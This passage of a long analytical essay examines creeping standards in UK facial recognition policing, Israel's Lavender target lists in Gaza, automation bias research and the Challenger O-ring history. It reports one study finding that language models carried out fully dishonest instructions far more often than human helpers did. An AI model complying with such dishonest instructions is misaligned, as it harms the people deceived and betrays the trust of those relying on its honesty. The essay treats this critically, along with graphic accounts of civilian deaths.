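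Neither figure shows who was misidentified. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people the Met's cameras wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. Ten cases is a small sample, but even if 40 percent of the passers-by had been black, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance only about once in 80 times. This doesn't necessarily mean the software is biased at the Met's setting, where the laboratory found no significant difference between groups, because the makeup of the watchlist also affects which passers-by resemble someone on it.

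### From Carnival to Croydon

The early results were poor. When South Wales Police scanned crowds around the 2017 Champions League soccer final in Cardiff, 2,297 of 2,470 alerts were wrong. A 2018 trial in Stratford, east London, produced no arrests (Dearden, 2018, *Facial recognition trial in London results in zero arrests, Metropolitan Police confirm*). The Metropolitan Police later told the government that its trials had correctly identified ten people and led to eight arrests, according to an answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business. The software and hardware had cost £240,000, and the force had no record of what it had spent on staff.

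The Met had also commissioned an outside evaluation. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) could confirm only eight of 42 matches as correct. Based on this result, Davies (2019), in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police*, reported that 81 percent of the people flagged were innocent. The Met instead divided its errors by the number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. The Register (2019) reported that Fussey and Murray wanted all live trials to stop until the police had dealt with their concerns. Murray also thought the legal basis for the trials was unclear. In January 2020 the Met announced that it would start using the cameras operationally.

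The courts did interrupt the program. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him while he was Christmas shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled the force's use of facial recognition unlawful for three reasons. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, its assessment of the effect on privacy was inadequate, and it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges rejected Bridges's argument that the scanning was disproportionate.

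Better documents and tests could fix each of these faults, so the judgment also served as a guide to making the practice lawful. South Wales Police suspended its use of facial recognition, then resumed it under new rules. The laboratory test of the Met's and South Wales's software followed. In April 2026 the Met won a High Court case of its own, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* quotes its commissioner calling the judgment a victory for public safety. In 2024, a false alert had led officers to stop one of the claimants, Shaun Thompson, as he passed London Bridge station. They held him for half an hour and asked for his fingerprints although he had shown them several identity documents, according to SE Londoner. They did not arrest him, so the Met can still correctly say that it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert.

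Wilding and Boffey found in *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars* that police in England and Wales scanned nearly 4.7 million faces in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and sent out camera vans at least 256 times, up from 63. In January 2026, the government announced 40 more vans. By March, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used the technology, according to POST.

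Facial recognition vans need crews and parking space. The Met sought funding to cover London's West End with fixed cameras, but scaled the plan back and chose Croydon, in south London, for the trial. Lindsey Chiswick, the national police lead on facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the force was expanding its use of the technology gradually and checking the results before each new step.

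The Croydon pilot ran from October 2025 to March 2026, with cameras on lampposts at both ends of the high street. Officers switched them on only during operations and watched the feeds remotely. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, 24 operations led to 173 arrests. Some of the people arrested were wanted for rape or kidnapping. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and there was one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5 percent lower than in the same period a year earlier.

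In January the Met had promised an evaluation of the pilot "in the coming months", according to Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026). The force published the results in a press release that also announced that fixed cameras in Croydon would continue as part of its regular deployments. The Met's record lists 12 deployments on the same street in the pilot's last three months and 13 in the five months after it ended.

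In June 2026 the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, set out plans for fixed facial recognition cameras across the West End and Soho by December and in more of London from 2027 (Metropolitan Police, *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). The following month London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, appeared to confirm their use on Oxford Street (Jaffer, 2026, *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*). Camera vans had already scanned about 41,000 people at Oxford Circus on one afternoon in February.

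The Met was meanwhile testing facial recognition on officers' phones to check the identity of people they stop. Londoners learned of this only in February 2026, when Khan confirmed it under questioning by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly. The London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026) points out that the Met was still denying on its website that it used such technology. Computer Weekly reported a six-month pilot with about 100 devices, costing £763,000. The Met now describes it as a test "before considering any wider deployment".

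### A trial that caught nobody

The railway trial is the best available test of whether a trial's results decide what happens next, because its results were so bad. British Transport Police, which polices the rail network, began scanning passengers' faces at London Bridge station on February 11, 2026. Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition* described this as a six-month trial. By July the force had run the cameras 18 times. McKay, citing the Guardian, reports that the trial cost about £321,000 and took nearly 100 hours of officers' time. The system produced one alert, which was for the wrong person.

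On August 10 the force extended the trial to November and added stations on the London Underground. Liang (2026) reported this under the headline *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

The force's defense is partly convincing. It told Jaffer that it had deliberately set a high threshold to avoid misidentifying people, and its watchlist covers only people linked to serious offenses such as robbery, knife crime and sexual assault. Few such people may have passed the cameras in 18 deployments, and critics of mass surveillance should prefer a short list. Officers on these operations also made 13 arrests, though none came from an alert.

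A trial "to assess how the technology performs in a railway environment", as the force put it, cannot fail, because any result is an assessment. Evidence could have stopped the program only if someone had said beforehand what result would count as failure. The test could have been a minimum number of correct alerts per hour of police time, or a comparison with a similar station that had the same number of officers and no cameras. Someone other than the police would also have had to judge the result, and the funding would have had to end on a fixed date. Surveillance programs can end, as they did when several American cities canceled contracts for license-plate cameras. In London, the police caught nobody in the Stratford trial and 173 people in the Croydon trial, and they carried on after both.

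A comparison would also help in judging Croydon's figures. The 173 arrests would probably have passed any reasonable test of whether the cameras help find people. The 10.5 percent fall in crime is much weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because the Met compared the area only with itself a year earlier. British Transport Police also saw crime fall during its operations, but its cameras had not produced one correct alert, so they can hardly have been the cause. The force attributed the fall to wider policing activity and extra officers.

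### How the watchlists and places widened

In *The Concept of Function Creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines function creep as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data system properly does. Under this definition, the system must change in kind, not just grow, and the change must happen in a way that lets it escape the debate it deserves.

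The number of deployments is therefore not in itself evidence of function creep. Neither is the matching threshold, which was 0.64 for every deployment in the Met's 2026 record. The watchlists changed more. Dearden wrote that police presented the Stratford trial as a way to find wanted violent criminals. In Croydon, 37 of the 173 arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions. At the 2026 Carnival, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The cameras served to check on the other 79, who had done nothing that called for arrest. Big Brother Watch (2025), a campaign group that opposes the technology, has argued that most of the people the Met's cameras flag are not wanted for arrest.

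A tool for finding fugitives has also become a tool for supervising people who are free, which is the kind of change Koops had in mind. There may be good reasons to check on sex offenders. In 2025 a court jailed a man whom officers had found with a six-year-old girl after a camera alert.

The lists have also grown, from about 16,800 names in early January 2026 to more than 18,700 in late August. The Met says it uses intelligence to build a bespoke list for each operation. On January 6 the list for Ilford, in east London, had 16,843 names and the list for Harrow, on the other side of the city, had 16,834. The similar sizes suggest that most of the names are the same wherever the cameras go.

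The railway trial helps explain the growth. Its watchlist, which was limited to serious offenders, produced no correct alerts among half a million faces, while the Met's much broader list led to about one arrest for every 2,700 faces in Croydon. A force that wants arrests from its cameras can add more people to its watchlist. Fraser Sampson, a former surveillance camera commissioner who now works for a company that sells the technology to shops, told the Guardian that everything depends on the watchlists.

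Use of the cameras has spread beyond the police. In November 2025 the Home Office tried them on travelers at Holyhead, a port in Wales, with watchlists of up to 4,868 people. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports that the trial covered about 7,500 faces and led to one arrest or similar outcome. Less than a year later, Home Office documents described using live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, which concerns a person's right to be in the country and need not involve a crime. According to the Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026), the3million, a group that represents EU citizens in Britain, objected that errors in immigration records could lead officers to the wrong people.

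Wilding and Boffey found something similar with still images. Police ran more than a thousand facial recognition searches on the passport database over two years, although people had supplied those photographs to get a passport. Internal documents called this use "not controversial". Officials had not asked the Information Commissioner, the regulator for personal data, for advice.

### With an end date in France, without a trial in America

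In May 2023 the French parliament passed a law authorizing an experiment with algorithmic video surveillance for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software alerted operators to eight kinds of event, such as an abandoned bag, a fire or a crowd surge, but did not identify faces. The authorization was set to expire on March 31, 2025, more than six months after the Games.

By October 2024, before the official evaluation was finished, ministers already favored general use of the method. The evaluation committee later found that the software was good at spotting people in closed areas but poor at spotting abandoned objects. Parliament still voted to extend the experiment into 2027, as part of a law on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. By then the original power had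 expired. The government then used its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics to propose extending the experiment, which had been created for an earlier Games, to the end of 2027.

The French case supports both sides of the ratchet debate. Officials wanted to keep the system before they had the evidence, and a weak evaluation did not change their minds. But the end date forced the government to ask parliament for the power again, in public, and a court was able to say no. In Britain, live facial recognition had no expiry date, so the police never had to make such a request.

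In the United States, immigration agents seem to have skipped the trial stage. In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported, from leaked emails, that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app compares it with government photographs, including those that border officers take of travelers. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, listed the app as in use in its inventory of AI systems. ICE had had access to it since May 2025 but had not finished the impact assessment that federal guidance requires before an agency deploys a high-impact system. McKay notes that in the summer of 2026 the department gave local police a similar app that searches 250 million entries.

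So a contested use can spread without a pilot. The department already had the photographs and the matching service from its checks at borders and airports, and it needed only a phone app to use them on the street. An announced trial, for all its faults, gives opponents something to measure. British police published their alerts and errors, so journalists and campaigners could calculate how often the cameras were wrong, and they also let Fussey and Murray observe the cameras in use. Americans had to rely on leaks and lawsuits.

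### Acceptance or erosion

The British government gives a different account, in which the police tried something new, made mistakes, fixed them and won the public over. The accuracy figures support it. SE Londoner reports that 87.5 percent of the Met's alerts were false in 2020, when there were only eight, and 0.56 percent in 2025. A Home Office survey found that 64 percent of the public supported police use of facial recognition and 11 percent opposed it, and POST says independent research gave similar results.

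After a public consultation from December 2025 to February 2026, the Home Office announced its plans on November 4, 2026. A new law will require police to use facial recognition proportionately and only where they believe wanted people could be present. An independent watchdog will be able to seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. Police will have to test the technology independently for bias, and there will be a statutory code of practice. If these plans become law, general rules and an outside inspector will replace a patchwork of police policies. Posner and Vermeule would see this as a measure that lasted because people found it useful, and democracies accept many new police powers in much this way.

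Headline figures on public support oversimplify the polls. In a survey of Londoners by the polling company Opinium, 70 percent supported some police use of facial recognition, but more than half wanted it only with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards, and 72 percent wanted the public to have a say. Jaffer notes that a facial verification company paid for that survey. Rowley says about 80 percent of Londoners support facial recognition, but a year earlier Chiswick had said the same proportion supported innovative police technology in general, including the cameras.

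The consultation also came late and was narrower than some people wanted. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, urged Londoners to tell the government that they did not want the cameras on their streets at all. But according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the main questions were which technologies the law should cover, who should be able to use them, when, and with what safeguards. By the time the government replied, the Met had announced its West End cameras and ministers had paid £11 million to triple the number of vans. Support in a survey is evidence of acceptance, but the public had no practical chance to refuse the cameras.

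Much depends on details that the government has not settled. The rule that police must believe wanted people could be present would exclude very little in a city where the watchlist has more than 18,000 names. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans on November 17 in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money to do its work. The answers are to come in the Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet put before Parliament.

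## How judgment becomes approval: target lists in Gaza

When a camera in Croydon wrongly matches a passer-by to the watchlist, the officer who walks over can look at the person, ask for identification and let them go. People whom the Israeli army wrongly listed as targets in Gaza had no such meeting, so if no one caught the error in the office, the army could bomb their family home.

The war began after Hamas-led fighters attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking roughly 250 hostages. Most of what outsiders know about the army's lists comes from Israeli soldiers who spoke anonymously. Six intelligence officers are the main sources for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the journalist Yuval Abraham reported with the Hebrew news site Local Call. For the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*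 (Kingsley, 2024), reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. The army disputes important parts of both accounts.

### From a phone to a bomb

In earlier wars, the Israeli army used the term "human target" only for senior commanders. Before the army could kill one at home, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was senior and find out where he lived and when he was there. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen people. After October 7, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a human target, whatever his rank, and this process could not handle tens of thousands of names.

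+972 Magazine's sources said the software got some cases wrong, such as that of a man using a phone that had once belonged to a Hamas fighter.

1. Data collection. Israel controls Gaza's telephone networks and gathers information on most of its 2.3 million residents. It has a record of whom the man's phone has called and where it has been, including the time when the fighter owned it.
2. A score. The Lavender software learned the characteristics of known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. The man's phone gives him a high score.
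3. A list. Officers set a threshold, and everyone who scores above it becomes a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people.
4. A brief check. An officer makes sure that the target is male, for instance by listening to his voice, because the military wings have no women. One senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and did dozens a day. The man passes.
5. An estimate of civilians. Tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alert an officer when the man comes home. Someone estimates how many civilians are in the building and compares the figure with the number the army allows.
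6. A strike order. If the estimate is within the limit, an officer can approve the attack. For junior targets the army usually chose unguided bombs, which were cheaper and could bring down the whole house.

By this account, nobody after the second step had to ask whether the man was a fighter. Each person treated the earlier answers as settled, which fits Kelman and Hamilton's theory of routinization. Unlike Hilberg's railway clerks, the officers knew that their work ended in deaths, but because the job was divided, none of them had to decide that a particular man should die.

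The decisions that mattered most looked like technical settings. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors were shouting for more. At the lower threshold, the software began to mark police officers and civil defense workers. A source who had worked with the data science team said that Lavender's training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, which made the software more likely to mistake other civilians for militants. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He told the magazine that in retrospect, "it seems like a serious decision I made."

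### The army's account

The Guardian published the army's full reply as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army denies using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources to keep information on militants up to date, and says the database is not a list of people the army may attack. It says analysts must independently examine every proposed target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own additional restrictions.

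The army also says in the statement that commanders must weigh the expected military advantage against the expected harm to civilians for each target individually, not by category. It says it estimates civilian harm by several methods and does not attack when that harm would be excessive. It says it judges a strike by what the commander knew beforehand, not by the result, and selects munitions to suit the target and its surroundings. According to the army, most of the munitions it uses are precision-guided, and pilots who drop unguided bombs rely on aircraft systems to calculate the release point.

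The army says that Hamas places fighters and weapons in homes, hospitals, mosques and schools and uses civilians as shields. It considers members of an armed group lawful targets, and says its legal policy on this did not change during the war. It says it investigates exceptional incidents, and it rejects outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also told the New York Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

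Some of Kingsley's evidence supports the army. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, one of them code-named Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. Some officers said they confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. But at least eight officers said checking varied by unit, and three said that in some units a listing in Lavender was enough. So it seems that the required procedure existed and that some units followed it.

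The denial that any software predicted who was a militant is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI center in Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, described a system that rated Palestinians by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the army had used the system in 2021 to identify Hamas missile squad commanders. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, judges that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully test the reports without access to the systems.

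*‘NAZA’* (2026) introduces a documentary by Abraham and Szor of the same name, the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film uses interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One described hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was at home, going about its ordinary life, and cleared the bombing anyway. Abraham and Szor conclude that the army killed civilians deliberately, not as a byproduct of strikes on Hamas.

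Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, replies that the system was designed to minimize casualties and that the film misrepresents it. Zlochin also doubts that the film's witnesses knew first-hand about the decisions they describe. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, argues that intelligence and estimates of civilian harm were inputs to commanders' decisions, not the decisions themselves.

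Grobman's objection fairly limits the testimony, because an intelligence officer who prepared a file cannot know everything the commander weighed. But the same division of labor limits the commander, who sees an estimate and a name without the recordings behind them. The army's records of approvals and refusals would show whether commanders rejected files regularly enough for their judgment to be a real safeguard, or so rarely that the information in the files determined the outcome.

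### An order at one in the afternoon

The greatest change in the rules was an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, while Israeli troops were still fighting Hamas inside Israel. The order, which had nothing to do with software, let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of militants and sites that had never been a priority, and risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Kingsley reports that the army had never given officers of that rank so much freedom. A senior officer explained that the leadership believed Israel faced an existential threat and also feared an invasion from Lebanon.

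The army's protocols already had four levels of risk, allowing zero, up to five, up to 10 or up to 20 civilian deaths. The order made the highest level the standard.

| Date | Rule on expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none; sometimes up to 5; rarely 10 or more |
| October 7, 2023 | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 in each strike |
| October 8 | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 a day |
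| October 10 | The army removes the daily limit |
| November 5 | Officers need special permission to risk more than 10 in strikes on low-ranking militants who pose no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes that risk more than 10, except on the most senior commanders |

The leadership raised the limit from five to 20 in a single afternoon, for stated reasons, rather than through many small increases that each looked tolerable beside the last. Most of the officers who applied the new limit had no part in setting it, and they did not have to persuade themselves that it was acceptable. This is a plain case of what Kelman calls authorization. The way officers checked targets changed more gradually. B. recalled that his unit checked Lavender's results at first, then came to trust the software and checked only that the target was a man.

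Two strikes on the same man show what the order changed. In 2014 the air force targeted the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Officers telephoned two neighbors and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone, including al-Najjar, got out alive. The new order made roof warnings optional, and officers rarely used them afterward. On October 10, 2023, without warning, a jet bombed the house he was visiting and killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. The army confirmed that it had targeted a member of Islamic Jihad.

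Under a limit of 20, a strike could comply with the rule even if 20 of the 21 people killed were civilians. American practice in the war against the Islamic State was much stricter. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said in 2021 that he had needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike that risked killing 15 civilians, and that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

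The daily limit was the only rule that capped total expected civilian deaths. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza*, notes that the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. At that pace, a limit of 500 would have allowed an average of just over one expected civilian death per target. The army dropped the limit after two days. Professor Michael Schmitt of West Point, whom the Times consulted, pointed out that mid-ranking officers might have read it as a quota to fill. Once it was gone, officers could approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

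Ben Daniel's wider argument starts from the fact that the law of war examines attacks one at a time, so a person can approve each of several thousand strikes without anyone having judged them as a whole. He believes that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start and that AI gave them the means by producing targets faster than the old procedures could. He cites a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet meeting held about 48 hours into the war. According to the report, when the chief of staff said 1,500 targets had been hit, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000 and said that he did not care about targets.

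Ben Daniel's point about individual approvals holds whether or not he is right about intent, which Israel denies. His claim that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI is weaker. The Gaza health ministry counted more than 15,000 dead, fighters included, in the first two months. It counted more than 30,000 over the following year or so, although +972's sources said by April 2024 that the army no longer mass-produced junior targets. The monthly toll was about three times as high in the first period, which fits his account. But in that period the army was also following its loosest rules of the war and dropping about six times as many munitions a month as it did the following spring. Nobody can therefore separate the effect of the software from that of the order that set those rules.

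The officers who worked with Lavender also disagree about how long it drove the bombing. One, E., said the mass strikes on junior militants lasted only a week or two. Others said the army began to accept Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war and added everyone on them to the tracking systems a few weeks later. Both accounts could be true if they describe different units, but they don't establish how many people were killed because of a Lavender score. E. said the strikes stopped because the army needed to save bombs. Other sources mentioned American pressure and said most homes were already damaged or destroyed. None of them said the army had decided the practice was wrong.

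### Counting the people in a house

A limit on civilian deaths protects people only if officers know how many civilians are present. In the most careful assessments, officers sometimes hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby, or tried to trace the phones of everyone who had lived in the building before the war, which could take more than an hour. They often had no time for this with low-ranking targets, and 17 soldiers and officials told the Times that the army routinely used a simple model instead.

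The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them the size of a few city blocks. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with the level before the war, and took the ratio as the share of residents who remained. It then applied that share to each building:

*estimated civilians = residents before the war × share of residents still in the sector*

If 16 people had lived in a house and phone use in the sector had fallen to a fifth of its old level, the estimate would be 16 × 0.2, or about three people.

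On November 16, 2023, the army struck a three-story house on the edge of Gaza City where 16 members of the Malaka family had lived before the war. The army said it was trying to destroy a tunnel, so this was not a Lavender target. Because the neighborhood had largely emptied, the formula would have estimated that only a handful of people were in the house. But dozens of relatives had moved in, and two surviving brothers counted 52 people in the house and at least 42 dead. The model could not account for the way people who flee tend to crowd together. It also counted people as absent when their phone batteries died or the network failed, and phone service across Gaza had failed several hours before the strike.

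The estimate could also be out of date. In mid-November 2023, officers tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after they had last checked where he was. He was not there, and the strike killed two women.

From November on, senior American officers repeatedly warned the Israelis that the model was producing badly wrong assessments. Analysts in the Israeli air force urged colleagues to check for civilians with drones, but for at least several weeks this had little or no effect. Eleven officers said that when the army reviewed a strike, it rarely tried to count the civilians killed, so nobody could find out how wrong the estimates had been.

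### Twenty seconds or twenty minutes

The table estimates how much work the short check saved. It assumes that officers checked each of the 37,000 names once, that B.'s 20 seconds was typical, and that 100 officers each worked 12 hours a day on nothing else. The figure of 100 is illustrative; the Times reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were looking for targets.

| Time per name | Total hours | Time for 100 officers |
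|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | About 2 hours |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 | About 10 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | About 31 days |

The last two rows are lower than one might expect. A team of 100 could have given every name 20 minutes in less than two weeks, or an hour in about a month, and the most intense phase of the bombing lasted about two months. These estimates are a little low, because officers had other work, the list kept changing and a militant's whereabouts would need checking again before a strike. An officer who defended the short check told +972 that in war there is no time to build a case against every target. That was true at the pace the commanders wanted. The army could not have struck so many people so early with a longer check, so the short check depended on a choice about speed.

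About two weeks into the war, army intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found that 90 percent had been correctly linked to Hamas. The army then approved the system for general use. A 10 percent error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly linked to Hamas.

The true figure could be higher or lower. If the sample held 300 names, chance alone would put the error rate anywhere from about 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,450 to 4,950 people. Lowering the threshold adds people who are more likely to be civilians, so an error rate measured at one threshold understates the rate at a lower one. The result also depended on what the checkers counted as a link to Hamas, which ran a government as well as an army. The voice check would have removed some errors, but if half the wrong names were women and officers caught every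 one, 1,850 wrongly listed men would remain.

The figure of 3,700 shows the size of the error the army was prepared to accept before any officer looked at a name. It is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list, and a strike on a wrongly listed man's home could also kill his family. One source explained that even without being sure about a particular person, "you know that statistically it's fine." A commander can use an average to predict how accurate a list will be overall, but not to determine whether the man with the second-hand phone is a fighter.

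That difference is central to the legal criticism. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the army used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, which put Israeli forces at risk of breaking the rule that attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians. Kurz (2026), in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak after an analysis concluded that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. These conclusions rest on published accounts of how officers used the software, and the army rejects those accounts.

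### Why reviewers agree with machines

Even with more time, an officer might have approved most of the names because of automation bias, which appears in similar laboratory tasks.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was their own side's or an enemy's, and could change their answer after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. A short course on how a targeting system works might therefore make an officer less careful.

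*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested the decision to kill more directly. Volunteers saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, had to recall which kind one of them was, and then decided whether to fire a missile at it. A robot gave its opinion, and they could change their minds. The robot's disagreements were random, but participants reversed themselves in most of those cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

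Neither experiment used trained officers, but a 2025 trial suggests that professionals can also be misled by AI advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI. One group received advice from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases. That group scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 percent for the physicians whose advice had no planted errors. The trial was small, but the physicians knew that such systems make mistakes and were free to ignore the advice.

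The effort of disagreeing also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review suggestions from an AI system in a data-labeling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged checked less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. An officer in Gaza who doubted a name would likewise have had to do extra work to justify the doubt, while approving the name took 20 seconds.

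These studies concern people who judge a machine's advice. Nils Köbis and colleagues looked at the people who give the machine its instructions, in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nature, 2025). Across 13 studies, they used a game in which participants rolled a die and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could gain by lying. When people reported their own rolls, about 95 percent were honest. Some participants instead delegated the reporting to a machine, in one of three ways:

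- They wrote explicit rules for what to report after each roll. About three-quarters stayed honest.
- They chose the data from which the machine would learn. About half stayed honest.
- They set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit. Only 12 to 16 percent stayed honest.

People cheated more when they could give vaguer instructions, because they could get the result without spelling out the lie. In further studies, language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human helpers did.

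The targeting in Gaza had the same structure as the cheating at dice, although war is very different from cheating for small sums and the officers who set Lavender's threshold were not trying to gain money. Nobody had to write an explicit rule to mark civil defense workers as militants, and such a rule would have been easier to refuse. Someone used a loose definition in the training data, someone else lowered the threshold because superiors wanted more targets, and the software added the civil defense workers to the list.

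The officers' remarks support a further explanation, that the machine's lack of emotion made approval easier. B. said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and added: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Heller would see the first remark as an argument for machines. The second is closer to Renic and Schwarz's fear that such systems weaken the operator's restraint, and both effects can occur in the same person.

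### Whether a human check protects anyone

Governments usually answer worries about automated decisions by promising that a person will review them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask, for the reasons the experiments suggest. He also argued that the promise of a safeguard makes it easier for officials to adopt flawed or controversial systems, whose real problems then go unaddressed, and that the reviewer becomes a convenient person to blame. Green would require agencies to justify using a system at all and produce evidence that its reviewers can catch errors, then get democratic approval.

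His argument closely fits the army's defense. The army answered questions about Lavender by describing an analyst's independent examination, and its description matches the written procedure. If some units did the examination in 20 seconds, the procedure did more to protect the army's reputation than to protect the people on the list.

The opposing view is that review fails when organizations set it up badly, so they should set it up well. Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct and intentions that suit the role. The Times investigation offers some support for this view. Some officers listened to a suspect's calls and confirmed him only when he spoke of his role in the military wing, a check that could have cleared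 the man with the second-hand phone.

According to +972, reviewers of junior targets had almost none of this. They had seconds for each name and did not have to look at the intelligence behind it. Their refusals would have made little difference to the bombing because, as another officer, C., put it, "You have another 36,000 waiting." The analysts and American officers who objected had better information about civilians but lacked the authority to change the method.

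Green and his critics therefore disagree less about what good review needs than about whether an organization will spend the time on it. The army turned to automation because careful review was slow, so every minute it gave back to the reviewers reduced the time it saved. The ten days in the table suggest that the delay was not prohibitive. An organization willing to accept that delay would also need to know whether its reviewers caught mistakes. The one test the officers describe measured how often Lavender was right. To test the reviewers, the army could have planted names it knew to be wrong among the others and counted how many they approved.

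## How standards shift without an open decision

The Israeli army's leadership ordered the higher limit on civilian deaths in October 2023, so it is easy to say who made that change. But no one ordered B.'s intelligence unit to check Lavender's results less carefully. The second kind of change is hard to oppose because nobody proposes it. The best-documented example comes from the American space program.

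On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Thiokol, the contractor, had built each of the shuttle's two booster rockets from steel segments and sealed the joints between them with pairs of rubber O-rings, with the second ring in each pair as a backup. The shuttle broke apart because the rings in one joint failed to seal on that cold morning, and burning gas escaped through the wall of the booster.

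### From no damage to acceptable damage

Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rubber rings, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. When gas began to erode them, engineers measured the damage after each flight and decided how much they could accept.

| When | What engineers found | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | – | No contact between gas and rings |
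| November 1981 | A ring eroded by 0.053 inches | They kept flying, and the next flight's readiness review did not mention the damage |
| February 1984 | Two more eroded rings on one flight | Erosion of up to 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Gas had blown past main rings, and one backup ring showed heat damage | A condition that was "not desirable but is acceptable" |
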